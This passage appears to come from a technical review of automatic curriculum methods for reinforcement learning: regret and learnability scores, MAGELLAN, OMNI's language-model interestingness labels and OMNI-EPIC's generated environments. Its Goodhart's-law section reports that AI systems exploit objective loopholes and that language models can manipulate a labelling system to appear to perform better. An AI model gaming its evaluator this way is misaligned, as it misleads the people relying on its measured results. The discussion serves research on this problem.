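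regret = return of the best possible policy − return of the learner

Regret, like the gap that PAIRED rewards, is zero for impossible levels and for mastered ones. Calculating it requires the best policy for every level, and finding those policies is usually harder than the training problem, so practical methods approximate it. PAIRED does this with its second learner. MaxMC takes the highest return the learner has ever had on the level and subtracts the return that the learner's network predicts. Positive value loss measures how far the learner's results exceed its own predictions.

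Rutherford and colleagues compared MaxMC and positive value loss with the learnability score in a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates around obstacles using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to prioritise levels that the robot could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to solved levels. The researchers suspect that the network predicts returns poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

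They then compared whole training methods in four settings: the robot alone, several robots together, and two kinds of grid world. They tested each trained learner on a large set of new random levels and looked at the levels where it did worst. Sampling For Learnability did better on these hard levels than the methods based on approximate regret. With a single robot, though, all the methods had similar average success across the full set, so the advantage was mainly on the hard levels.

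For the single robot, they also tested something close to true regret by excluding all unsolvable levels and ranking the rest by 1 − p. This did as well as the learnability score. Regret therefore seems to be a sound criterion, and the approximations are the weak point. When they included unsolvable levels, ranking by 1 − p worked badly because those levels got the highest priority.

### Tasks that depend on luck

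Three invented tasks show how much the measures can differ. The learner is improving quickly at task A and has almost mastered task B. Success at task C depends on a coin flip, so practice can't improve it. The table leaves out the correction for luck and the reweighting, and it estimates regret as the best result so far (1) minus the recent success rate.

| Task | Recent success | Gradual success | Learning progress | p(1 − p) | Estimated regret |
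|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, improving | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| B, nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Learning progress ranks A first and C last. p(1 − p) ranks C first, and C stays at or near the top however long the learner trains on it. Estimated regret puts A ahead for now, but C overtakes it once the learner solves A more than half the time. C's true regret is zero because even the best possible policy wins only half the time. The estimate is wrong because it treats a lucky result as one the learner could achieve every time, a weakness that Kanitscheider and colleagues also point out.

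Rutherford and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to deterministic environments with a pass-or-fail outcome. The problem is more pressing for DiCode, the system Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) present in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. DiCode has a language model write practice levels for a complex game with a lot of randomness, and it uses p(1 − p) to decide which levels to replay and build on. Mitsides and colleagues concede that DiCode would keep selecting a level whose success rate stays near one half through luck alone. They expect this to be uncommon because DiCode's goals are combinations of game achievements that depend mostly on skill. They propose adding learning progress to the score, so that a level loses priority if its success rate isn't changing.

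That should work for task C, but only approximately, because luck also affects the measurements. If each test consists of 20 attempts, the two averages for a coin flip typically differ by 0.01 or 0.02, as much as the real progress on task B. More attempts per test would reduce this noise. The correction for random actions would also help with a pure coin flip, since a random player wins as often as the learner, but it wouldn't help with jungle planks, which take skill as well as a lucky start.

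The learnability score, p(1 − p), is more practical for newly generated levels because it needs only one batch of attempts, whereas learning progress requires measurements from at least two points in training. A sensible combination would use learnability for new levels and give learning progress more weight as measurements accumulate.

### Predicting progress on untested goals

Testing the learner on every goal is practical when there are a hundred or even a thousand. With 25,000 goals, ten attempts at each would take 250,000 episodes for a single round of measurements. The program could instead record results only for the goals the learner practises, but it would then miss improvement on the others. A person could also sort the goals into groups and let the program track each group's average, but that person would have to know already which goals belong together.

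Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict the success rate of any goal from its description. Their learner is also a language model, Flan-T5, a small Google model from 2022 with 248 million parameters. It reads a description of the scene, chooses actions and improves through reinforcement learning. A second copy of the same model becomes the predictor:

1. The predictor reads the goal and the starting scene. A small network on top converts its internal representation into a probability of success.
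2. After the learner attempts goals, training adjusts the predictor to match the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes, with more weight on the latest ones.
3. The program keeps the last 100 saved versions of the predictor.
4. To estimate learning progress on a goal, it takes the absolute difference between the newest version's prediction and the oldest version's.
5. It usually chooses goals in proportion to this estimate. The share of goals chosen at random starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

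When the learner succeeds at growing carrots, training also changes the predictions for goals with similar representations, such as growing tomatoes. The program can therefore estimate progress on growing tomatoes before the learner has tried it.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world they wrote for this purpose. The learner can pick up objects, grow a plant with water, feed the plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions in the right order. Each goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene. There are almost 20 million combinations, and most are impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene that has no water. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% required only picking something up, and 0.1% involved carnivores.

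In the main experiment, the learner trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, with eight runs per method. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random choice, with learning progress measured only on practised goals, and with learning progress measured over expert-defined groups of goals. They did not include a method that tests every goal, because it required too much computation. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four categories. The method with expert groups learned faster, but it started with a lot of useful information, because one group contained all the impossible goals.

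They also checked the predictions on goals outside the training set. The table shows the average difference between predicted and actual success rates over the course of training.

| Type of new goal | MAGELLAN | Practised goals only | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
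| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that records only practised goals predicts zero success for any new goal. This prediction was perfect for carnivores only because the learner it trained never managed to grow one. MAGELLAN made its largest errors on carnivores, where it overestimated how well the learner's new skill would carry over to unfamiliar scenes.

In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. If the learner was still learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN recognised similar goals in the new set and training continued smoothly. If the learner had stopped improving at everything, MAGELLAN had no progress to extend to the new goals, so it searched at random. In that case the expert groups were more useful, because the program could quickly rule out the impossible goals.

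The predictor learned which goals were related largely from the learner's successes and failures. Before training, Flan-T5's representations showed no visible grouping of the goals, and the predictor gave nearly every goal a success probability of about one half. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the small network on top, the learner never got beyond growing plants. With full training, the predictor came to group goals by type, and even grouped impossible goals by which object was missing.

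Little-Zoo suits this approach because it has no randomness and goals with similar wording often require similar actions. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising to real-world learning. Another system, *HERAKLES* (2025), has adopted a similar approach and trains a language model to predict whether its low-level controller can achieve a goal. *Learning on the Job* uses a much cruder method for untried problems. If the model solves more than half of its current batch, the program raises the estimated success rate of every untried problem, and otherwise it lowers them all. This can track general improvement but can't detect when the model has improved at geometry but not at algebra.

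### Asking a language model

A designer can describe the learner to a general-purpose language model and ask whether a task is within reach, instead of training a predictor. Voyager does this every time it chooses a task. This method requires no test episodes, and it works for tasks that the learner has never solved, where learning progress and p(1 − p) are both zero.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has never managed to peel an egg. The task looks too hard from the robot's record, but if it can already handle other delicate objects, it may just need more attempts. A language model could infer this from a list of the robot's skills. They gave GPT-4 some examples of learnable and interesting tasks, and it picked out similar ones and explained its choices. They only demonstrated the model's answers and did not train a learner on the tasks it chose.

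A language model can also misjudge what a learner knows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 treated "gather wood" as pointless for a learner that could already "collect wood". But the learner received each task as a set of arbitrary word codes, which did not show that the two verbs mean the same thing. Its measured success rates on the two tasks were different, which would have exposed the mistake. GPT-3 changed its answer once the prompt explained how the learner processed words.

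Difficulty ratings have similar problems outside games. According to *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025), ratings from language models vary with the wording of the prompt, the subject and the model used. It is also hard to check why a model gave a particular rating.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) combines measurement with a language model's judgement. It starts from a weakness of learning progress that more accurate measurement can't fix. Always training on the task with the most expected progress is the best strategy if all tasks matter equally, practising one doesn't affect performance on the others, and practising one doesn't make later learning easier. Most curricula exist because the last two conditions are false. For example, making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter is valuable mainly because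 it lets the agent go on to collect stone and iron.

Before training starts, they give a language model descriptions of the tasks, the learner and the training setup, and ask which tasks would help with which others. Each link gets a strength between 0 and 1. Leaving out a normalising step, the priority of task m is

priority(m) = h(LP(m)) × [w(m) + αD(m)]

Here LP(m) is the measured learning progress on task m, h converts it into a nonnegative value, w(m) is the task's importance, D(m) is its expected benefit to other tasks, and α sets how much that benefit counts. To calculate D(m), the program finds the strongest chain of links from m to each unsolved task. It multiplies the strengths along the chain, applies a discount for each step, and multiplies the result by the importance of the task at the end. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a task two links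 away adds 0.58 times its importance to D(m).

This formula still gives no priority to a task without measured progress. For tasks on which the learner has had little or no success, the language model also lists the skills that a learner would normally have before direct practice becomes useful. The program can then use the learner's measured success on those skills to estimate whether it is ready to practise the task. The language model answers questions only once, before training, so all later changes come from the learner's results.

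Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. The gains were largest when the aim was to master a single goal. With the combined method, the learner improved substantially on some goals where using learning progress alone had achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to do well on all 256, the benefit was modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could call on whole behaviours it had already learned, presumably because it can reuse earlier skills more directly.

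When a learner has already attempted a task many times in a fast simulator, its measured success is a better guide than a language model's estimate. Measured success reflects what that learner can actually do, including limitations that the prompt omits. If there are too many tasks to test but their descriptions are related, a trained predictor like MAGELLAN can use results from some tasks to estimate success on the others, although it needs thousands of outcomes for training.

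A language model's judgement is most useful when there are few or no results to measure, such as when a task is new, the learner has never succeeded at it, or each attempt takes a lot of time or computation. Voyager suits this approach because a trial may include only 40 tasks and the agent rarely repeats one. In longer training runs, the program should treat the model's estimate as a first guess and give it less weight as results come in. If the learner has failed hundreds of times at a task the model rated easy, the program should probably set the task aside for a while, or someone should check its success test for a bug.

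## Judging which learnable tasks are worth learning

Learning progress and p(1 − p) identify tasks that a learner can improve at, but neither rules out trivial variations, such as endless rearrangements of silverware. An example in Crafter is learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues used a language model, which they call a *model of interestingness*, to separate the trivial variations from the rest. They count a task as interesting, roughly, if it is worth learning and sufficiently different from what the learner can already do. They leave the definition loose on purpose because people can recognise an interesting task without being able to write down a rule for it.

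Other researchers did write down rules, and *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) reviews where several of them fall short. One rule rewards a learner for reaching situations it has rarely visited, but learning stagnates once the learner has visited everything about equally often. Another rewards situations that a predictive model gets wrong, but it can't distinguish what the model hasn't learned yet from randomness, which no model could predict. Rewarding learning progress copes with randomness, but it can't rule out learnable tasks that aren't worth learning, such as collecting a fourth piece of wood.

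### How OMNI labels tasks

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 in Crafter because it was the best model available when they ran those experiments. They later used GPT-4 in BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions in English.

The Crafter prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and gives three worked examples. In one, the player is already good at collecting wood. The example labels collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as boring, and collecting water, making a stone sword and placing a furnace as interesting. The prompt then lists the tasks the real learner does well and the tasks GPT-3 has to label.

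The BabyAI prompt asks GPT-4 to act as a mentor and to explain its reasoning before giving the labels. Its examples label recombinations of mastered instructions as boring and anything with a new kind of action as interesting, regardless of difficulty. One example describes a learner that can go to objects, pick them up and open doors, and labels a sequence of five instructions as interesting because two of them involve putting one object next to another. A beginner would almost certainly fail at this sequence, so OMNI relies on learning progress to hold such tasks back.

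OMNI updates the labels each time it tests the learner:

1. Sort the tasks by the learner's success rate, smoothed to reduce noise.
2. Take the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and label it interesting.
3. Show the language model all the interesting tasks so far, as things the learner does well, and ask which of the remaining tasks are boring.
4. Label those tasks boring, and go back to step 2 until every task has a label.

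If the learner is best at collecting wood, that task gets the first interesting label, and GPT-3 then labels collecting two to ten pieces as boring. The next task to be labeled interesting might be placing a table. Collecting wood keeps its interesting label even after the learner has mastered it, but the learner then rarely practices it because its learning progress is close to zero. The prompt describes tasks further down the list as mastered even if the learner rarely succeeds at them. The labels therefore depend on how the tasks relate to each other as well as on what the learner can do.

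To decide how much practice each task gets, OMNI starts with a weight based on learning progress. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one interesting task and nine boring ones all have the same learning progress. The interesting task's share of the practice is

1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001) = 1 / 1.009 ≈ 0.991

Suppose ten tasks have equal weight from learning progress, and the model labels one interesting and the other nine boring. The interesting task gets about 99% of the practice and each boring task gets about 0.1%, whereas without the labels each would get 10%. A boring task would need 1,000 times as much weight from learning progress to get as much practice as the interesting one. In practice, then, the labels determine which tasks the learner works on, and learning progress determines how its time is divided among them. Wrongly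 labelling a task interesting wastes some of the learner's time, but wrongly labelling it boring means the learner hardly practises it until the label changes.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

For Crafter, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to find food and fight monsters, and treated the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all of them repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of coal or making three stone swords. They also added 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks that existed only as names on the list, and the program counted every attempt at them as a failure.

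The learner saw the game as images and received a reward of 1 for completing its assigned task. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times, for 100 million time steps per run. They counted a task as learned if the success rate was at least 20%. The table shows the median over the ten runs.

| | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) |
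|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks chosen at random | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

Learning progress accounts for most of the gain in the total number of Crafter tasks, because it steers the learner away from the 1,023 unlearnable ones. The labels matter more for the interesting tasks. With the labels, the learner mastered nearly all 15.

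OMNI's learner also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, even though it rarely practised them. Collecting five pieces of iron requires the same tools as collecting one, so a learner that reaches iron sooner can soon do many of the repeat tasks too.

OMNI's advantage depends partly on the mix of tasks. With 90 repeats and 15 interesting tasks, a curriculum without labels would spend 86% of its practice on repeats if all the tasks had equal learning progress. Fewer repeats would reduce the advantage. But in a truly open-ended system, trivial variations could outnumber worthwhile tasks by far more than six to one.

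BabyAI is much harder for a learner that starts from nothing. Its world has four small rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Zhang and colleagues used tasks made of one to five instructions, each telling the learner to go to something, pick something up, open a door or put one object next to another. This gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks. OMNI learned only eight of them, twice as many as learning progress alone. Its average success rate across all tasks was 0.75%, compared with 0.59% for learning progress alone. On tasks with one or two instructions, OMNI averaged close to 16%. Its advantage over learning progress alone was consistent across runs, but this is weak evidence that OMNI helps a learner with difficult sequences.

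OMNI also beat learning progress alone in the original version of Crafter, which includes hunger and monsters. That test was smaller, with three runs of 30 million steps per method.

### Comparing the language model with simpler filters

To test the language model's labels, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own. In Crafter, they marked the 15 original tasks as interesting and everything else as boring. In BabyAI, they marked only single instructions as interesting. Learners trained with these labels did about as well as those trained with OMNI, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference.

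Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting, but their result supports a narrower conclusion. They had decided in advance that repeats were boring, and the examples in GPT-3's prompt labelled repeats of a mastered task that way, so GPT-3 only had to apply the same pattern to other items. This is useful because nobody had to label 1,128 tasks by hand, but it doesn't reveal much about GPT-3's own judgement.

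In another experiment, they replaced the language model with a sentence-embedding model and a program that grouped tasks with similar embeddings. Once a task was labelled interesting, the program labelled the rest of its group boring. When the only boring tasks were repeats, this did as well as GPT-3. Recognising that "collect 2 wood" resembles "collect 3 wood" evidently doesn't require any sense of what is worthwhile.

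The language model was more useful when the boring tasks were less obvious. Zhang and colleagues added a compound task for each of the 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. A learner that can do both parts gains little from practising them together. GPT-3 clearly outperformed the embedding model here. The embedding model may have treated "collect wood and stone" as novel because its description is longer than the others. It may also have treated "collect coal" as familiar because the phrase resembles "collect wood", even though collecting coal is the new skill.

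They also tested synonyms by giving each of the 15 tasks, and each of the repeats, six names. Collecting wood, for example, was also called gathering, harvesting, procuring, acquiring and amassing wood. The table gives the number of tasks learned in both tests, with interesting tasks in brackets. Each run lasted 30 million steps.

| Added tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI | OMNI with revised prompt | Hand-written labels |
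|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 67 (9) | 96 (11) | – | 101 (11) |
| Synonyms | 302 (53) | 307 (66) | 393 (66) | 389 (66) |

When the task set included synonyms, the learner mastered barely more tasks with OMNI's original prompt than with learning progress alone. GPT-3 had labelled the synonyms boring because the prompt didn't explain how this learner processed words. After Zhang and colleagues added that explanation, the number of learned tasks rose to 393.

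The hand-written labels counted synonyms as interesting, which fits poorly with a method based on human notions of interest. Most people would surely find "gather wood" pointless for a player who can already "collect wood". The task was worth practising only because of how this learner processed words. The curriculum should choose tasks that help the learner, even if people don't find them interesting.

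The main test's definition of boring was also debatable, because many Crafter tasks require the player to complete an earlier task several times, such as collecting wood. The filter seems to have done no harm here, presumably because the learner collected extra wood anyway while practising harder tasks. In another game, a rule against repeats could remove a step the learner needs.

### Inventing tasks in a kitchen

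In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model chose tasks from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulator, where GPT-4 invented the tasks. The learner moved around a kitchen and could pick up, open, slice or switch on objects. GPT-4 was told which tasks the learner did well (succeeding more than 60% of the time) and which it couldn't do yet. It then proposed three new tasks meant to be both learnable and interesting. The prompt contained no worked examples, so this is a better test of the model's own judgement.

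In one example, the learner can find an apple, a knife and a potato, but it can't find the bread or a plate, pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 recommends simple interactions with objects the learner already recognises. It proposes slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Slicing seems ambitious for a learner that can't pick up an apple, but the other two are sensible next steps.

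GPT-4 also writes each task as a sequence of conditions that a program can check. For slicing the potato, the potato must be visible, then the knife, and then the potato must be sliced. New tasks join a list, and learning progress determines how often the learner practises each one.

After a million time steps, OMNI's learner had mastered a median of 13 tasks over ten runs. A learner given random tasks mastered none, and one that used learning progress to choose among random tasks mastered two.

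Random tasks are a very weak baseline. The program that generated them combined up to ten sets of conditions, excluding only impossible ones such as picking up the fridge. One example required the learner to break an egg it was holding, then move a potato to the sink and cut up some bread. A beginner has almost no chance of doing that by luck, and learning progress can't help if every task on the list is too hard. GPT-4 may have done better simply because it proposed short tasks. Random tasks with only one or two conditions would have been a fairer comparison. It would have been better still to tell GPT-4 to propose learnable tasks without mentioning interest, which would have isolated the effect of asking for interesting ones.

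A related problem is that the scoring rewards a method for proposing easy tasks. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the learners on infinitely many tasks, so they tested them only on tasks that had already come up in training. Finding the coffee machine, finding the toaster and finding the kettle would count as three tasks, although they come close to the trivial variations that OMNI is meant to avoid. Testing every learner on the same separate set of kitchen tasks would have shown whether the 13 tasks reflected broader ability.

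### Do language models agree with people?

OMNI assumes that a language model's judgements resemble human ones. Gangloff points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC relied on such judgements without comparing them with people's choices. Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people for OMNI-EPIC, but asked them whether a robot had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting.

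Gangloff compared a language model's ratings of theorems with mathematicians' judgments. Mathematicians show which theorems they value when they mark them as main results, name them or put them on lists of important theorems. Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, rate the significance of theorems from a large computer-checked library based on their statements. When Gangloff paired a main result with an unmarked theorem from the same field, the model rated the main result higher 76% of the time.

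The judge did much worse with close variants, which are the harder part of OMNI's problem. Gangloff had a language model write narrower, weaker and more general versions of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and kept the versions that another model could prove. The judge picked the original 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. Variants of a theorem are subtler than collecting a fourth piece of wood, and a current model might do better. Gangloff also suggests comparing the variants with each other, which is closer to what OMNI does when it shows the model a list of earlier tasks.

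*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate mathematics contest problems and some altered versions of them. The models' average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's ratings explained 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

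Two of their other findings are less encouraging for curriculum design. People's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, whereas the reasoning models ranked problems nearly the same way on both. An interestingness model that mostly tracks difficulty adds little to a curriculum that already measures difficulty. The models' ratings also matched people's poorly on problems written by language models. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. In a system like OMNI's kitchen, every task the model has to judge comes from a language model.

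A third study, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collected judgements from more than 450 people on 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. Before playing, about 20 people per game rated how much fun it would be. Models that answered immediately matched these ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but the more advanced ones weren't consistently closer to people's ratings. These results are a reason to let an interestingness model reason before it answers, as GPT-4 did in BabyAI but GPT-3 did not in Crafter, and not to assume that a stronger model's judgements will be closer to people's.

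None of these studies trained a learner on the chosen tasks. The fun of a game or the elegance of a theorem may also be a poor guide to which skill a robot should practise next. The studies do show that agreement with people varies a lot with the type of comparison, and that it can be weak when the choices are similar or when a language model wrote them.

### Goodhart's law and human feedback

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier formulas for novelty and diversity by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that the same applies to their own method. If someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the interestingness model labels interesting, the labels might eventually stop indicating which tasks are interesting. For example, if the model tended to label tasks with unfamiliar nouns as interesting, the generator might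 learn to produce many wood-collecting tasks that differ only in their names.

OMNI's experiments can't settle whether this would happen, because almost nothing in them was optimized to get good labels. The task lists in Crafter and BabyAI were fixed, so the tasks couldn't adapt to the labels GPT-3 or GPT-4 gave. In the kitchen environment, GPT-4 invented tasks but was not trained to make them score well. The danger grows when a system trains the task generator on the labels, or generates a huge number of candidate tasks and keeps the highest rated.

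Experience with other AI systems suggests that the concern is serious. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, many of them by exploiting a loophole in the objective. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and OMNI. The paper argues that large pretrained models haven't removed the problem of loopholes and can make it worse. It gives an example close to the case at hand, in which language models can manipulate a labelling system so that they appear to perform better.

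Zhang and colleagues propose to keep updating the interestingness model with human judgements, which they call *open-endedness with human feedback*. The approach follows a method used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It was hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but people could recognise one, so they compared attempts and a model learned to predict their preferences. For OMNI, people would rate some of the tasks the language model labelled, and further training would bring its labels closer to their ratings. Researchers could repeat this as often as necessary.

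This proposal is reasonable, but OMNI doesn't test it. If a generator exploits the labels, people would have to rate its latest tasks, because ratings of older ones wouldn't reveal a new loophole. Zhang and colleagues would also have to decide whose ratings to use. In Mishra and colleagues' study, people disagreed considerably about individual problems, and most models didn't reproduce that range of opinion even when they matched the average.

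Human ratings might not have corrected GPT-3's mistake with synonyms either, because people would probably have made it too, but the learner's results did. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the learner's success rates on tasks with the same meaning. Both models identified the difference in rates and relabeled the synonyms as interesting, without being told how the learner processed words.

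## Writing the task and its world as code

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 could invent only tasks that used the objects and actions the simulator already provided. OMNI-EPIC, a successor first released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025, removes much of this limit by having a language model write code for the world as well as the task.

### From the archive to a trained robot

Faldor and colleagues start every run with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing a staircase, and kicking a ball into a goal. The robot learns these from scratch. After that, each new task goes through the same steps:

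1. The program picks a task from the archive at random. It then looks up the five learned tasks and the five failed tasks most similar to it, by comparing embeddings of their descriptions and code.
2. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, receives these tasks with their code and describes a new one. The description covers the layout, any moving objects and what the robot has to do.
3. In a separate call, Claude 3 Opus writes the environment in Python, with five worked examples to follow. The program has separate functions for resetting the world, moving it forward, calculating the reward, ending the episode and checking for success.
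4. If the code still doesn't compile after five repairs, the program drops the task and asks for another.
5. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting.
6. The robot trains on the task for two million time steps. Its neural network starts as a copy of the one that solved the most similar task in the archive.
7. If the robot succeeds, the task enters the archive as learned. If it fails, GPT-4o gets one chance to revise the environment, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the robot fails again, the task enters the archive as a failure.

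In step 1, Faldor and colleagues chose to have the program look up similar tasks so that the model could use them as stepping stones. Suppose the ten tasks include a solid bridge that the robot can cross, a bridge with gaps that it can also cross, and a bridge where it failed to push a box. From these, the model can work out roughly where the robot's ability ends and propose a task just beyond that point. Tasks that are as different as possible, such as a staircase, a football pitch and a row of dominoes, would reveal much less about any one skill, although they might seem a better way to get variety.

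Both models run at temperature 0, so they give nearly the same answer whenever they get the same prompt. The random choice in step 1 adds variety by directing the model to different parts of the archive. The second interest filter is there because the model that proposes tasks is given only a small part of the archive and could repeat something it hasn't been shown. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to check that it is new. They expect later models to be able to process much more of the archive at once, though they suggest that access to only part of it might help creativity.

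### Gaps, moving segments, and both together

One run shows how the archive can build up a harder task. In the original bridge task, the two end platforms are 50 metres apart and the robot has to jump gaps of 2 metres. The robot learned to do this. Claude then proposed a bridge without gaps whose five segments move up and down. In the generated code, the height of segment i at time t, in metres and seconds, is

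zᵢ(t) = sin(π(t + 0.4i))

Each segment completes a cycle every 2 seconds and is a fifth of a cycle ahead of the one before it. Two neighbouring segments can therefore differ in height by up to 1.18 metres, so the robot has to time its crossing. At every time step the robot receives

reward = b + (d_before − d_after) / Δt

Here b is 1 while the robot's body is higher than the surface of the start platform and −1 otherwise, d is the horizontal distance to the centre of the far platform, and Δt is the length of the time step. The second term is the robot's speed towards the far platform.

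After the robot had also learned to cross the moving bridge, Claude proposed a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The robot started from the network trained on the moving bridge and succeeded. That network had started as a copy of an earlier one, most likely the one trained on the bridge with gaps, so the robot had probably already practised both skills.

The combined task is also gentler than either earlier task. Its gaps are 1 metre wide instead of 2, and neighbouring segments differ in height by at most 1 metre. This is a sensible way to introduce a combination, whether or not Claude intended it.

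### Two tasks the robot failed

Claude also generated a task in which the robot had to push a box across the moving bridge to a target on the far platform. The episode ended if either the robot or the box fell off, and the robot never learned the task. Later tasks in the run still involved crossing platforms, some of them moving, but none required the robot to push anything across. Pushing reappeared on a large flat surface where the only place to fall was the edge. Faldor and colleagues attribute the change to the record of failures in the prompt. The record is meant to have this effect, but one run can't prove that it caused the change.

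In the other example, the robot had to cross 30 metres of ground with ten randomly placed rocks and trees, and touching any of them ended the episode. When the robot failed, the system produced an easier version with the same goal. Faldor and colleagues say this version has fewer obstacles, but in the code the number falls only from ten to nine, apparently by accident. The new program arranges the obstacles in a square grid, so it takes the square root of ten, rounds down to three, and builds three rows of three.

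Two other changes matter more. The grid leaves straight lanes 3.5 metres wide between the obstacles. A collision now reduces the robot's reward without ending the episode, so a robot early in training can hit a tree and still learn from the rest of the course.

### Programs that run but build the wrong task

The repair step catches errors that stop a program from running, but it can't detect when a program runs and builds something other than the task described. The published code contains several such mismatches.

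In one task, the robot has to jump between moving platforms above water, and falling in should end the episode. Claude's code represents the water as a solid blue box and ends the episode only if the robot's body sinks below the top of the box, which can't happen because the box holds the robot up. A robot that misses a jump lands on the box and can drive on towards the far side. A later task with lava has the same fault, even though one of the worked examples in Claude's prompt correctly ends the episode as soon as the robot touches the lava.

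Another mistake appears in the revised version of a task in which the robot kicks a ball into a goal that slides from side to side. The original version has no rule for ending the episode early. The revised version ends it when the ball goes out of bounds, but the code treats every negative coordinate as out of bounds, even though the field is centred on zero. The ball starts on the centre line, so the episode ends if the ball rolls even slightly to the negative side, where the goal spends half its time. The revised task is therefore probably harder than the original.

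These mistakes affect the curriculum as well as the individual tasks. If a coordinate error makes the robot fail, the archive records that the robot can't score in a moving goal, and the task proposer may avoid similar tasks. If the robot crosses the water by driving over it, the archive may record a jumping skill that the robot doesn't have. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than Claude 3 Opus did in 2024. A quick precaution would be to run a few scripted robots in each new world before training, including one that drives off the platform, and check that the episode ends when it should.

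### The training runs

Faldor and colleagues carried out five short runs in which they trained a robot, and longer runs in which they assumed it would master every task. The robot is a small wheeled model of R2-D2 from *Star Wars* with six actions: wait, drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, and jump. They chose it because having so few actions speeds up learning. It receives the positions and speeds of its joints and a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. It learns with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the environment and practises largely inside that model.

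In the run described in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest filter rejected 1. These counts depend on generated success checks, which human judges agreed with only 72.7% of the time. Each task took about an hour on two NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada GPUs and 32 CPU cores, so a run of this length takes roughly a day. That is little compute by the standards of the field, but the time per task explains why the runs stop at around 25 tasks.

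The clearest evidence that the robot built on earlier skills comes from a comparison over all five runs. When each network started from one that had solved a similar task, the median share of tasks learned was 63.2% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 69.5%). When networks started from scratch on the same tasks, with the same two million steps per task, it was 36.8% (31.6% to 53.7%). The intervals overlap, but the difference is large and in the expected direction. A copied network has also had more training in total, including all of its predecessors' training. That is the purpose of a curriculum, but it means the comparison doesn't show any saving in total computation.

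The share of tasks learned fell as the runs went on, while the gap between the two conditions grew. Faldor and colleagues conclude that the tasks were getting harder, and the growing gap supports this. The falling share could also mean that the proposer was getting worse at matching tasks to the robot's ability.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Tasks learned in the run shown |
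|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Past tasks chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks in the prompt | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

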